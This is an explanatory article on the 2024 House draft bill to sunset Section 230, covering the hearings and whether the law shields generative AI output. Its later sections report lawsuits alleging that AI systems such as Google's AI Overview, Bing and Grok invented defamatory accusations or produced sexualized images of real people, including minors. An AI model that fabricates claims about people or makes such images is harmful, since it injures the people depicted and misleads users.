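# The 2024 House proposal to sunset Section 230, and liability for what generative AI produces

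## What Section 230 does, and how Congress came to consider ending it (1996 to April 2024)

Section 230 of United States law has, since February 1996, shielded websites, apps and other online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, and also shields them when they take posts down. Both Facebook and a local newspaper with a comment section rely on it. In May 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a draft bill to end it on a set date. Their complaint was mostly about social media, but by then companies were also selling chatbots and image generators, and lawyers disagreed about whether a law written for message boards covers what those systems produce.

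### Two rulings about message boards

Defamation law had long treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper that prints a defamatory accusation is liable as if it had made the accusation itself, while a library or newsstand that distributes it is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory content. Early online services fit neither category well, but courts had to choose one. The Congressional Research Service's overview, *Section 230* (2024), covers two cases in which courts chose differently.

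The first, *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), concerned a publication called Rumorville, which an outside company loaded straight onto CompuServe's system. A federal court in New York found that CompuServe had no more editorial control over it than a newsstand would, and applied the distributor rule. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a user had accused a brokerage firm of fraud on one of Prodigy's boards, and the firm sued Prodigy for libel. Prodigy ran screening software and had "Board Leaders" who deleted messages that broke its guidelines. Nobody there read every message before it went up, and nobody could have. A New York state trial court ruled that Prodigy was a publisher all the same, because it had made a "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control. (The brokerage's leaders pleaded guilty to manipulating stock in the same period, as the law professor Mary Graw Leary (2024)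 noted in *Prepared Written Testimony*.)

Together, the rulings gave online services a good reason to stop moderating, because a forum that deleted some abuse became liable for the libel it missed, while one that deleted nothing was treated like a newsstand. Representative Chris Cox, a California Republican, called the Prodigy ruling, *Stratton Oakmont*, "backward". He and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, offered the amendment that became Section 230. The House and Senate negotiators of the final text wrote that overruling *Stratton Oakmont* was one of the section's specific purposes.

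The amendment was part of the Communications Decency Act, which was meant to keep indecent material away from children. The Supreme Court struck down other parts of that act in 1997, but Section 230 survived. People still argue over how much the act's purpose matters when interpreting the section. Leary reads it as a child-protection measure that courts turned into something else. Section 230's defenders emphasize its policy statements about a free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

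### The text

Most disputes over Section 230 concern one 26-word sentence, subsection (c)(1) in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. It bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Courts have read "interactive computer service" broadly, to include Google, Amazon and Craigslist, companies that sell broadband, and libraries or employers that give people access to a computer.

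Whether Section 230 protects a company therefore usually depends on who made the content. Under subsection (f)(3), an information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it. A company can be only a service for one paragraph on a web page and a content provider for the next. The words "in part" and "development" leave room for argument about how much a service can do to a user's post before it becomes partly responsible for the content.

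Subsection (c)(2) deals with removal. A service is not liable for restricting, in good faith, material it considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It is also not liable for giving others the tools to filter such material. In a memo to members, staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) used the common nicknames "sword" for (c)(2) and "shield" for (c)(1).

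Subsection (e) sets out the exceptions. Section 230 is no defense to a federal criminal charge, and it does not affect intellectual property law or communications privacy law. States may enforce laws that are consistent with the section, but it overrides those that are not. The override matters because defamation and negligence are mostly matters of state law.

Congress has narrowed Section 230's protection once, in April 2018, with a law known as FOSTA. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had held that Section 230 protected Backpage, a classified-advertising site, against a suit by plaintiffs whom traffickers had sold through its listings. FOSTA lets trafficking victims bring federal civil claims against a service if its own conduct amounts to the federal trafficking crime. It also lets state prosecutors charge conduct that would violate federal trafficking law or would fall under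 the new federal offense of running a site to promote prostitution. These changes also apply to conduct from before 2018. FOSTA kept the protection for removing content in good faith.

### A comment under a news article

Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports on its website that a builder took deposits and vanished. In a comment under the article, a reader falsely adds that the builder once went to prison for arson.

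The builder can sue the reporter and the newspaper over the article. Because the newspaper's staff wrote it, the newspaper is the content provider and (c)(1) does not protect it. He can also sue the reader over the comment, if he can find out who the reader is. He cannot sue the newspaper over the comment, although it sits on the same page and earns the same advertising money. If the newspaper deletes the comment, the reader would lose a suit over the deletion.

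Small changes to the facts can change whether Section 230 applies. If the newspaper printed the same comment on paper as a letter to the editor, it would face the ordinary publisher's rule, whereas an Illinois appeals court applied Section 230 to a letter on a newspaper's website. If an editor trims the comment, Section 230 probably still applies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, protected a site operator who had edited parts of an email before posting it. If an editor adds the arson line himself, he has created that content, and the newspaper is responsible for it.

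A defendant that loses Section 230's protection can still win the case, because the builder must have a cause of action, here defamation, and prove it.

Now suppose he emails the newspaper to say the comment is false, and the newspaper leaves it up. A newsstand given the same notice would know what it was carrying. A 1997 ruling determines whether the newspaper is then liable.

### *Zeran v. America Online*

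An unidentified user of America Online (AOL) posted an advertisement for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran's home number and "ask for Ken". Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement, received threats and complained to AOL. AOL promised to remove the advertisement and did, but a similar one replaced it. Zeran sued, arguing that Congress had ruled out publisher liability but left distributor liability in place, so AOL became responsible once he had told it about the posts.

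The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, unanimously rejected this argument. Chief Judge Wilkinson reasoned that someone who distributes a libel also publishes it, so "publisher" in (c)(1) includes distributors. He added that if a complaint were enough to create liability, a service would have reason to delete whatever anyone complained about. It would also have reason not to look at its own boards, because doing so could give it the knowledge that made it liable. That second effect would have recreated the *Stratton Oakmont* problem.

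*Zeran* also set out a test that courts still use, under which Section 230 bars suits over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to post, withdraw or alter something. Courts then applied Section 230 well beyond defamation, dismissing a negligence suit by a girl whose attacker had met her through MySpace and claims that Facebook had helped a terrorist group reach recruits.

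Mary Anne Franks (2024), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, makes the textual case against *Zeran*. Franks teaches law at George Washington University and heads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against online abuse. She argues that "publisher" had a settled meaning in defamation law and that Congress's silence about distributors was deliberate. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested much the same in 2020, pointing out that Congress had imposed distributor liability elsewhere in the same act. Based on the text alone, this reading seems at least as good as Wilkinson's. But it does less to address his worry about how services would respond to a large number of complaints, some from people who merely dislike what a true post reveals.

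Some courts have narrowed the doctrine without overturning it. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let a suit proceed against Snapchat's maker over a filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the claim was about the product's design. A year later the Fourth Circuit itself held that (c)(1) applies only where a claim depends on the content being improper, though several courts elsewhere have declined to follow that ruling.

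### Why it matters when a case ends

A defendant usually raises Section 230 in a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case on the complaint alone. If the motion succeeds, the case never reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service looked at federal rulings up to September 2009 and found that almost all of those involving Section 230 came before trial.

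Plaintiffs' main grievance is that a dismissal on immunity comes before discovery. Leary points out that victims therefore cannot obtain the platform's internal records, which show what it knew and when, or try to prove their case. The public learned how Backpage worked with traffickers largely through a two-year congressional investigation. Franks adds that discovery is useful to legislators and later plaintiffs even when the first plaintiff loses.

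Defendants see the same stage as the expensive part of a lawsuit. A service with a sound defense may still spend heavily before it can use that defense, an expense that a large company can absorb but a volunteer-run forum cannot. The political scientist Allison Stanger (2024), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, reports the fear that defamation suits could exhaust Wikipedia's funds, though she doubts it would happen. Both sides describe the effect accurately, but they disagree about who should bear the cost of a case whose facts nobody outside the company yet knows.

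### The bills that went nowhere

McMorris Rodgers said that members had introduced nearly 25 bills to amend Section 230 over two Congresses, and she blamed lobbying by large technology companies for the failure of all of them (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at C&T Legislative Hearing on Sunsetting Section 230*, 2024). *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* (Vinals Musquera, Hickey and colleagues, 2025) lists more bills, including some that affect platforms' liability without amending the section. Most got no further than referral to a committee.

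The list suggests another reason besides lobbying, which is that many members wanted to change Section 230 but in opposite directions. Representative Paul Gosar, a Republican, wanted to protect removals only when the material was unlawful, which would have pushed services to leave more up. Representative David Cicilline, a Democrat, wanted to remove (c)(1)'s protection for anything a service had recommended, which would have pushed services to promote less and perhaps to take more down.

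That explanation is incomplete, because the EARN IT Act also stalled despite having many Senate sponsors from both parties. The bill would have opened services to civil suits and state prosecutions over child sexual abuse material, and let courts consider a service's use of encryption as evidence.

McMorris Rodgers and Pallone had both proposed narrower changes before their 2024 sunset draft. Pallone's Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of October 2021 would have removed Section 230's protection where a platform knew, or should have known, that a personalized recommendation materially contributed to physical or severe emotional injury. It exempted platforms with fewer than five million monthly visitors, and results that a user had searched for. McMorris Rodgers led a separate reform proposal in the same Congress.

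In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a student killed by terrorists in Paris argued that Section 230 did not protect YouTube's recommendations. The Supreme Court declined to decide the question.

### The hearing of April 11, 2024

The committee's communications subcommittee then called Franks, Leary and Stanger to testify. *Transcript* (Gabby Miller, 2024), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, records the exchanges. Bob Latta, the Republican chair, complained that platforms silenced conservatives while leaving up drug sales. Pallone said judges had expanded a modest provision into near-complete immunity and that Congress should not wait for them to reverse course. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who had helped negotiate the 1996 act, still supported protecting users' speech, but thought a platform that selects content for each user should have to defend that choice in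 court.

All three witnesses at the hearing wanted the law changed. The advocacy group Free Press Action (2024) responded the same day by urging Congress to strike a balance. TechFreedom (2024), a Washington think tank, defended the law to the committee the following month, arguing that it had let the internet flourish and opened mass communication to ordinary people.

The witnesses differed on what to change. Franks would keep (c)(1) but narrow it. A service would lose protection if it intentionally encouraged, solicited or earned revenue from the harmful speech, or showed "deliberate indifference" to the harm. She would also replace "information" with "speech", so that a company would first have to show that the case concerned speech rather than, for example, a gun sale. Her revenue clause looks wider than the rest of her plan. A platform funded by advertising earns something from nearly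 every post, so a court that read the clause literally would leave it little protection.

Leary would keep the protection for good-faith removal and end the other immunity in victims' civil suits and in state enforcement against acts that are also federal crimes. Platforms could be held liable for illegal or exploitative material that they knew or should have known about. They could defend themselves at trial by showing that they had taken reasonable care, under a standard that a federal agency might write. Because platforms would have a defense to liability instead of immunity from suit, most cases would again go through discovery.

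Stanger went furthest and proposed deleting the 26 words. She argued that reform might once have been enough, but that generative AI had changed that. She also thought Congress should have given the law an expiry date in 1996. She expected courts to develop First Amendment rules in place of the shield, and wanted any repeal to include protection against "gotcha" lawsuits. Her plan would reopen the 1995 question of whether a service that moderates is liable for what it misses. The legal scholar Benjamin Zipursky, whom Franks quotes, reads (c)(2) as forbidding courts to treat moderation as a ground for liability. If he is right, moderating would not by itself make a service liable even without (c)(1), but courts have had little need to settle the point with (c)(1) in place.

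## The draft bill and the hearing of May 2024

A month after the April hearing, McMorris Rodgers and Pallone released a draft bill that would end all of Section 230, including the protection for removing posts in good faith. Stanger had wanted to delete only the 26 words of (c)(1).

### One sentence and a deadline

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Section 230 Sunset Act* (2024) is a discussion draft, with blanks for the sponsor's name and the bill number. Its one operative sentence would have become subsection (g) of Section 230: "This section shall have no force or effect after December 31, 2025." The draft contains no replacement and no transition rule. FOSTA expressly applied to earlier conduct, but this draft leaves open whether a service sued in 2026 over a post from 2024 could still use Section 230 as a defense.

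The sponsors released the draft on May 12, 2024, and explained it the same day in a Wall Street Journal op-ed. According to excerpts in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Leaders Unveil Bipartisan Draft Legislation to Sunset Section 230*, "Big Tech" would have 18 months to work with Congress on a new legal framework, "or lose Section 230 protections entirely".

The draft bill would have ended Section 230, but its sponsors presented the sunset as a threat they hoped not to carry out. Committee staff wrote in a memo for the hearing, later quoted by the law firm Proskauer, that the intent was not to have Section 230 actually sunset. McMorris Rodgers told the hearing that her goal was not for the law to disappear. Pallone sounded less attached to the law. He said it had "outlived its usefulness", but that a sunset would give Congress time to decide which parts to keep.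 On the day of the hearing, he told a reporter that he hoped for enough support to "just repeal it", according to Communications Daily's *House Commerce Hears Section 230 Proposal as Senate Judiciary Eyes Parallel Effort* (2024).

The draft set a fixed date for the sunset, so every month Congress spent passing it would have left less time to negotiate a replacement. A presidential election also fell before that date. Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican who liked the bill, expected the next president to lead the negotiations.

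### The case for letting people sue

The communications subcommittee heard three witnesses on May 22. Miller (2024) published the transcript as *House Hearing on "Proposal to Sunset Section 230"*. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer for people injured through online platforms, supported the draft. Marc Berkman, who runs the Organization for Social Media Safety, a consumer group, also supported it. Kate Tummarello, who heads Engine, a nonprofit that advocates for startups, opposed it.

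Goldberg said she had lost more cases because of Section 230 than anybody she knew. *Written Testimony of Carrie Goldberg* (Goldberg, 2024) describes several. A former boyfriend of Matthew Herrick impersonated him on the dating app Grindr, and over ten months more than 1,400 men came to Herrick's home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about 50 times and got only automated replies. He sued over the app's design, arguing that a company sending strangers to each other's doors should be able to exclude abusive users. A federal judge dismissed the case because the harassment would not have happened without the profiles the former boyfriend wrote, and an appeals court agreed in 2019.

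Goldberg calls this the "but-for" theory, under which Section 230's protection covers everything that follows if a user's content appears anywhere in the chain of causes. She says a judge applied it even to Amazon's own sales, in a suit by families whose relatives had killed themselves with a chemical they bought there. The families sued Amazon as a seller, but one sentence of their 42-page complaint mentioned user reviews. Goldberg argued and lost these cases, so her account is one-sided. Still, Justice Thomas cited Herrick's case in 2020 as an example of how far courts had stretched the law.

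She also argued that ending Section 230's protection would not by itself make anyone liable. Her best example is *Ziencik v. Snap* (2023), in which the plaintiffs blamed Snap, Snapchat's maker, for failing to report harassers to the police. The judge found that Section 230 did not protect Snap but dismissed the negligence claim because the company had no legal duty to make such reports. The other claims also failed.

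Goldberg therefore expected no surge of lawsuits. Companies already ask judges to dismiss cases on several grounds, and the grounds other than Section 230 would remain. Injury lawyers, who are usually paid only if they win, have little reason to take a case over a rude post. Thirty-five states also have "anti-SLAPP" laws, which protect speakers from suits meant to silence them. These laws require a plaintiff to show early, usually without discovery, that the claim is likely to succeed, and a plaintiff who fails pays the defendant's legal fees.

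Berkman argued that companies in other industries weigh safety against profit because people they injure can sue them. He said that if he wanted to build a new kind of car but could not afford seat belts, he could not sell the car. The comparison suits Herrick's claim, which was about how Grindr built its product, but it suits a libel claim against a forum less well because the forum does not write its users' comments.

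### What a defense costs

Tummarello opposed the draft because of what lawsuits would cost startups. The average seed-stage startup, a company funded by its first outside investment, has about $55,000 a month to cover all its expenses, including salaries. In *Testimony of Kate Tummarello*, Tummarello (2024) puts the cost of defending a lawsuit at tens of thousands of dollars with Section 230 in place and hundreds of thousands without it, even if the startup wins.

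*Debunking Two Big Myths From the Recent Hearing on Sunsetting Section 230* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, breaks the figures down by stage. Getting to a motion to dismiss typically costs $15,000 to $40,000, and going through discovery and trial costs $100,000 to $500,000. At $500,000, one lawsuit would use up nine months of the average startup's budget. These numbers also come from Engine, so they do not independently confirm Tummarello's.

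Goldberg disputed how many cases would reach trial, not what a trial would cost. ITIF wrote that without Section 230, services would have to pay six-figure fees every time someone sued, but some suits could be dismissed early on the other grounds Goldberg listed. Neither she nor her opponents had a count of the cases that only Section 230 ends early.

Tummarello also argued that most of the damage would happen without a lawsuit. Startups already receive letters threatening lawsuits over patents or disability law, she said, and they pay to settle. A letter about a user's post would be even easier to satisfy, because the startup could just delete the post. Goldberg replied that giving in to pressure does not create a tort. That is true, but it does not address Tummarello's question of whether a small company would bother to defend a user's post, even one it was legally free to keep.

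Berkman also replied that if platforms could remove content so aggressively, they could already be removing the plainly illegal material. Tummarello's argument is stronger here, because deleting one post that a letter identifies takes a few seconds, while finding every illegal post among millions is much harder.

Berkman and Goldberg had a stronger argument about company size. Goldberg pointed out that every small business in other industries faces lawsuits, and that responsible ones buy insurance. She also thought people exaggerated the danger to Wikipedia, whose parent foundation reported assets of $274 million in 2023. The foundation has won cases in countries without Section 230. A French court found it not liable because it had not known that the content was unlawful. That reasoning would not protect a service that had received a complaint and left the post up.

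### Exempting small firms, or banning the conduct

Neither side wanted to end the shield only for large companies, an obvious compromise. When Latta asked where the line should go, Goldberg said some of the most malicious sites are tiny. Omegle, a video-chat site that matched strangers, including children with adults, was run by one person and had 60 million visitors a month. Tummarello said any threshold would be arbitrary, because a service can have many users and almost no staff or profit, and that startups hope to grow past it anyway. When Rick Allen, a Georgia Republican, suggested a sunset for large platforms only, she answered that users of Facebook groups would lose out too.

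McMorris Rodgers had her own reason to doubt that an exemption would win support. Her earlier reform proposal had exempted small companies, but she said they opposed it anyway.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, rejected the premise that the world would be better "if we just all sued each other more often". He said Congress could ban the specific conduct it objected to, such as recruiting children for sex. He asked Berkman what a platform should do about cyberbullying, since teenagers may disagree about whether a remark about an ugly shirt is bullying. Berkman said it should remove bullying that breaks its own rules once somebody reports it. Obernolte replied that Congress could require that without getting rid of Section 230.

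ITIF proposed a longer list of similar measures, including a federal ban on sharing intimate images without consent, new advertising rules and more money for investigating child sexual abuse material. The problem with all of these is enforcement. Federal criminal law already applies to platforms, but Goldberg told the hearing that the Justice Department never holds the industry responsible. That was an overstatement, since the department shut down Backpage in 2018 and a jury convicted three of its former owners in 2023. She also objected to the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill requiring platforms to reduce certain harms to minors, because government officials would enforce it and an injured child would still have no claim.

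A ban that let victims sue would answer much of that objection. If Congress rejected the sunset, Goldberg's fallback was to deny immunity in cases of child exploitation, sexual abuse, terrorism and stalking, and in cases where a platform knew that content broke criminal law. This is fairly close to what Obernolte was asking for, and a deal between the two seems plausible. The sponsors claimed that Congress would not make such deals without a deadline.

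### Would the deadline have worked?

Before the draft could set a deadline, it had to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. If McMorris Rodgers was right that lobbying had killed the earlier bills, the same companies, with more at stake, would have lobbied against this one and could have blocked it too.

TechFreedom argued, in a letter that law professors also signed, that the main obstacle was that members wanted opposite changes to Section 230. If so, her plan makes more sense, because members on both sides could vote for an expiry date alone without resolving their disagreement. But they would then have had until the end of 2025 to resolve it, and nothing in the draft made that easier.

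If the draft had become law, companies that liked Section 230 would have needed Congress to pass a bill rather than simply do nothing. Berkman was right that this would get them to negotiate. Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, had doubts about the sunset, but when Tummarello called it a very blunt tool, he replied that it was supposed to be.

But the deadline would have given the same leverage to anyone who preferred no liability shield. Tummarello warned that the industry's harshest critics in Congress would have no reason to negotiate. Pallone's remark about just repealing the law supports her warning, as do the comments of senators who told Communications Daily they were ready for repeal. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators who wanted the law gone could have blocked any replacement.

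If the talks failed, startups and volunteer forums would probably have suffered most, although the sponsors were aiming at the largest companies, which can pay for moderators and lawyers. TechFreedom suggested that these companies might shape the new rules to burden their competitors, or "just run out the clock". In *For the Sake of Free Speech, Keep Section 230*, a letter from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Melugin similarly argues that the largest companies grew under Section 230's protection and would have every incentive to deny it to future rivals. They seem unlikely to welcome a lapse, though, because they host the most posts and have the most money, so plaintiffs' lawyers would target them first.

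Congress could also have postponed the sunset date. Chamber of Progress' *New Bill Would Sunset Section 230* (2024), from a tech-industry coalition, compares the plan to the federal debt limit, where forced deadlines have brought the country close to default without reducing the debt. If the comparison holds, the most likely result was a series of short extensions. TechFreedom also feared repeated extensions, because lawmakers attach unrelated amendments to any bill that has to pass. But hardly anyone in Congress wants a default, while several members wanted Section 230 to end. That made the threat of a sunset more believable than the threat of a default, and an accidental lapse more likely.

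### A restaurant review on January 1, 2026

Suppose Congress had passed the draft and then failed to agree on a replacement for Section 230. On New Year's Day 2026, a wheelchair user writes on a small review site that a restaurant has no accessible restroom. (Tummarello's written testimony uses a real startup of this kind as its main example.) The next day, the restaurant's owner emails the site that the review is false.

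The reviewer's position is unchanged. The owner can sue for defamation but will lose if the review is true. The First Amendment also protects opinions, such as a complaint that the food was dull.

The site's position is less certain. Before the email, a court would have to choose between the newsstand rule of *Cubby* and the publisher rule of *Stratton Oakmont*, both trial-court decisions that other courts need not follow. The First Amendment supports the newsstand rule, since the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. California* (1959) that a city could not punish a bookseller for an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it. Tummarello herself expected courts to treat platforms much like bookstores in many cases.

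TechFreedom made the starker prediction that services would have to stop moderating or face liability for everything they hosted. That assumes courts would follow *Stratton Oakmont*, and they might well not. But the draft would also have repealed (c)(2), the basis for Zipursky's argument that moderation cannot count against a service. A lawyer advising the site in January 2026 could not have ruled out that courts would apply the publisher rule. Some sites might have stopped checking posts altogether, as Wilkinson had warned in *Zeran*.

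Even the newsstand rule protects the site less once the email arrives, because the site may then have reason to know that the review is false. State courts would decide whether one email from an interested party is enough, and they could disagree. If the site keeps the review and the owner sues, he will allege that the review is false and that he told the site so. A judge considering a motion to dismiss generally has to assume that his factual claims are true. In a state with an anti-SLAPP law, the site has another way to seek early dismissal. In the other 15 states, the case may go to discovery. Goldberg's prediction that weak cases would end as early as they do now looks doubtful here, because the owner's case is not weak as pleaded.

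The site can avoid all of this by deleting the review. The reviewer would have little to sue over, because the First Amendment protects a site's choice of what to publish, as ITIF notes. Since deleting the review costs almost nothing and keeping it could be ruinous, a sensible small site deletes it, whether or not it is true. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urges Congress To Reject The "Section 230 Sunset Act"* (2024) predicts the same for reviews on Yelp and Amazon and for newspaper comments.

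The same pressure would help people with a real grievance. The builder falsely accused of arson by a newspaper commenter could email the newspaper and expect a response. Herrick could bring his case against Grindr again if the same thing happened to him in 2026. He might still lose, as the plaintiffs did in *Ziencik*, but the judge would have to rule on whether Grindr owed him a duty or sold a defective product. If the judge let the case proceed, he could find out how many other people had complained.

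The sunset would have had little direct effect on much of what members complained about. Most disinformation and most posts that promote extreme diets are lawful, so usually no one would have had a cause of action. Conservatives whose posts a platform removed would also have had little to sue over, and platforms worried about liability would probably have removed more posts.

States could have changed that by creating new grounds for suing platforms, within the limits of the First Amendment, because Section 230 would no longer have overridden their laws. Tummarello described why this worried her. She lost a pregnancy at 22 weeks in the summer of 2022 and relied on online groups of women who had been through the same thing. Some states have since proposed making it illegal to run a website that helps people seek reproductive care. Lizzie Fletcher, a Texas Democrat, was also alarmed by such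 laws but thought the answer was a federal statute protecting that care, rather than Section 230.

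## Does Section 230 protect what generative AI produces?

The May 2024 hearing was mostly about what users post, but members repeatedly raised AI-generated text. Chatbots were spreading quickly, and search engines had begun to generate their own answers to questions. If Section 230 never covered those answers, ending it would take little legal protection away from the companies that produce them.

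### What members asked about AI

McMorris Rodgers predicted that AI would "redefine what it means to be a publisher" and make existing harms worse. Pallone (2024), in *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Frank Pallone, Jr*, argued that major search engines had already taken "an intentional step outside of the shelter" of Section 230 when they started showing their own AI content in place of links to other sites.

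Walberg told Goldberg that the three professors at the April hearing had said Section 230 should not apply to generative AI, and asked whether she agreed. She did, because the platforms generate that content themselves. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, later asked whether the law was losing relevance as companies released AI tools that it probably did not protect. According to Miller's transcript, Goldberg answered that companies would all use Section 230 to avoid liability anyway. Her answers are consistent because she thought the law, properly read, excluded AI, but she had lost cases under the "but-for" theory, which companies could also invoke for chatbots since a user always contributes at least a prompt.

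Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had attended a conference where generative AI companies hesitated to say what data they had trained on but were clear that they did not want liability for the results. He asked whether denying them Section 230 protection would push them to invest in better data. Berkman said yes, and Goldberg expected the threat of lawsuits to make products safer.

Allen asked Tummarello about Perplexity, a search company that uses AI to write a single answer from many web pages. She declined to take a position but saw "compelling arguments" against protecting such answers. She worried that Congress would write rules with ChatGPT in mind that would also apply to startups whose chatbots tell hotel guests when the pool is open. Allen then asked about an answer that cites its sources, so that readers can see it consists of third-party content. Tummarello said only that policymakers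 would want to encourage disclosure, and nobody at the hearing answered this harder question.

Before the hearing, a committee aide told Axios that lawmakers of both parties broadly agreed that Section 230 should not protect generative AI. The aide added that the difficulty lay in how to define AI or algorithms.

### Who provides a chatbot's answer?

The case against protection rests mostly on the statute's wording. Section 230 covers only content from another provider, not content that the service helped to develop even in part. A chatbot composes its answer using a model that a company trained and runs, so the company is at least partly responsible for the answer and cannot say that it only passed on someone else's words. According to *Reason*, Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section, reads it this way. The law professor Eugene Volokh does too, in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*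 (2026).

Courts, however, have not taken "in part" literally. Many use a "material contribution" test, under which a service loses protection only if it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains the test through a case about Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site. The Ninth Circuit protected the site's open text box, where users could describe the roommate they wanted, even if some descriptions were discriminatory. It did not protect search and email tools the site had built to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

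A company can fail this test without writing anything. Accusearch, a website, sold telephone records that it had paid outside researchers to obtain. A federal appeals court held Accusearch responsible because it had paid for confidential records in order to disclose them. A company might also pass the test even though its AI system wrote every word of a summary, if the summary added nothing to the libel in the page it summarized.

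One of several arguments for protecting AI companies is that the user's prompt produces the answer. A commentator cited by the Congressional Research Service argued in 2023 that ChatGPT was "entirely driven by third-party input" because it wrote nothing until somebody asked. This argument is weak when the prompt contains no accusation, because asking a question does not make the user the author of the answer.

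A better argument for protection is that the output draws on text other people wrote. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that a Google search result wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. Google had automatically removed spaces and changed the font of text from another site, and a federal appeals court held that these edits did not contribute to the alleged libel. Two trial courts also protected search engines' autocomplete suggestions, reasoning that a suggestion shows only that other people have connected a name with certain words. Language models also predict which words are likely to come next. But a reader learns more from a sentence saying that a person was convicted of fraud than from seeing the word "fraud" beside the person's name in a search box.

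AI companies could also argue that a model's output is third-party content because the model only "remixes" its training data. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman (2026) responds with Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have heard, and are still liable for the defamatory sentences they put together. Baughman is not neutral, since her firm represents the activist Robby Starbuck in a defamation suit against Google, but she seems right on this point. If familiar words made a sentence third-party content, newspapers could claim that their own articles were third-party content too.

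Some companies might argue that the chatbot is the other content provider. The statute defines a provider as a "person or entity", and software run by the defendant is not obviously either. A hotel that uses another company's model could argue more plausibly that the other provider is the model's developer, which is a separate company. The strength of that argument would depend on how much the hotel's own instructions and data shaped the false answer.

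### Four ways to call a builder an arsonist

In the earlier example, a newspaper commenter falsely accused a builder of having gone to prison for arson. If a chatbot instead invented that accusation when a customer asked about him, and it appeared in neither the prompt nor any source, Section 230 almost certainly would not protect the chatbot's company. A sunset would therefore change very little, except that the builder would no longer have to argue that Section 230 doesn't apply.

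Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges something similar in a suit against Google. It says Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River for deceptive practices. The pages Google cited allegedly contained no such claim. Customers canceled contracts, and Wolf River wants more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026.

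Now suppose that the commenter did write the accusation, and the chatbot accurately reports that a commenter made it. The company has a good argument under *O'Kroley*, because the accusation came entirely from the commenter. The builder can reply that the company composed the sentence and so is responsible for it "in part", in the statute's words. A court would probably be more willing to protect a close paraphrase than a summary that drops the words "a commenter says" and presents the accusation as fact. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide for platforms, treats AI summaries of user reviews as an open question. A sunset could matter a great deal here, because someone who repeats a libel can be liable for it, and the company would have lost its best defense.

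An answer can also combine accurate facts into a false statement. One plaintiff sued over a summary in Microsoft's Bing search engine that mixed facts about him with facts about a man with a similar name, who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. The sources may have been correct about both men, but Microsoft's system combined the facts in a way that defamed the plaintiff, so the result looks closer to an invented accusation than to a faithful summary.

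In a third version, a rival builder tells the chatbot to write a post saying that the builder went to prison for arson. The argument from the prompt is strongest here, because the user supplied the accusation. If the chatbot only fixes the grammar, it resembles the site operator whom the Ninth Circuit protected for editing an email. If it adds the name of a prison and a quotation from the judge, the company has a much weaker claim to protection for those details. A sunset would remove a plausible defense, though perhaps one the company would rarely need, because the text's only reader knows it is false until the rival shows it to someone else.

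Three teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that its Grok chatbot had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. The legal reporter Amy Miller (2026) suggested in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the case could test Section 230. A user may have supplied the photo and the request, but Grok allegedly made the sexual image, which is the unlawful part. In another suit, four people allege that Grok generated sexualized images of them without consent. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI asked a federal judge in San José to halt that case while it sought a transfer to Texas.

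Finally, the rival posts the chatbot's text on a social network that had no part in writing it. Section 230 protects the network, just as it would if the rival had written the text himself. A sunset would end that protection, as it would for any other user post. If the network's own AI tool wrote the text, the network is both host and author, and it would have trouble claiming protection for the writing.

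A sunset would therefore have had the least effect on cases where a chatbot invents an accusation, which was people's main worry, and a much greater effect on services that host users' posts.

### What courts have decided

The clearest ruling on Section 230 and AI-made text came in *Bouck v. Meta* in March 2026. The plaintiffs had lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock, which scammers advertised on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, a tool that generates additional text and images to promote an advertiser's message. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, rejected Meta's Section 230 defense at that stage. He accepted that the tool needed the scammers' ideas, but wrote that the resulting language "is still the creation of Meta."

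But on the same day he held that Section 230 did bar the claims in *Suddeth v. Meta*, which also involved fraudulent stock advertisements. Those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, but did not allege that its AI had helped write them. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter caution that the judge in *Bouck* had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true and made no findings of fact.

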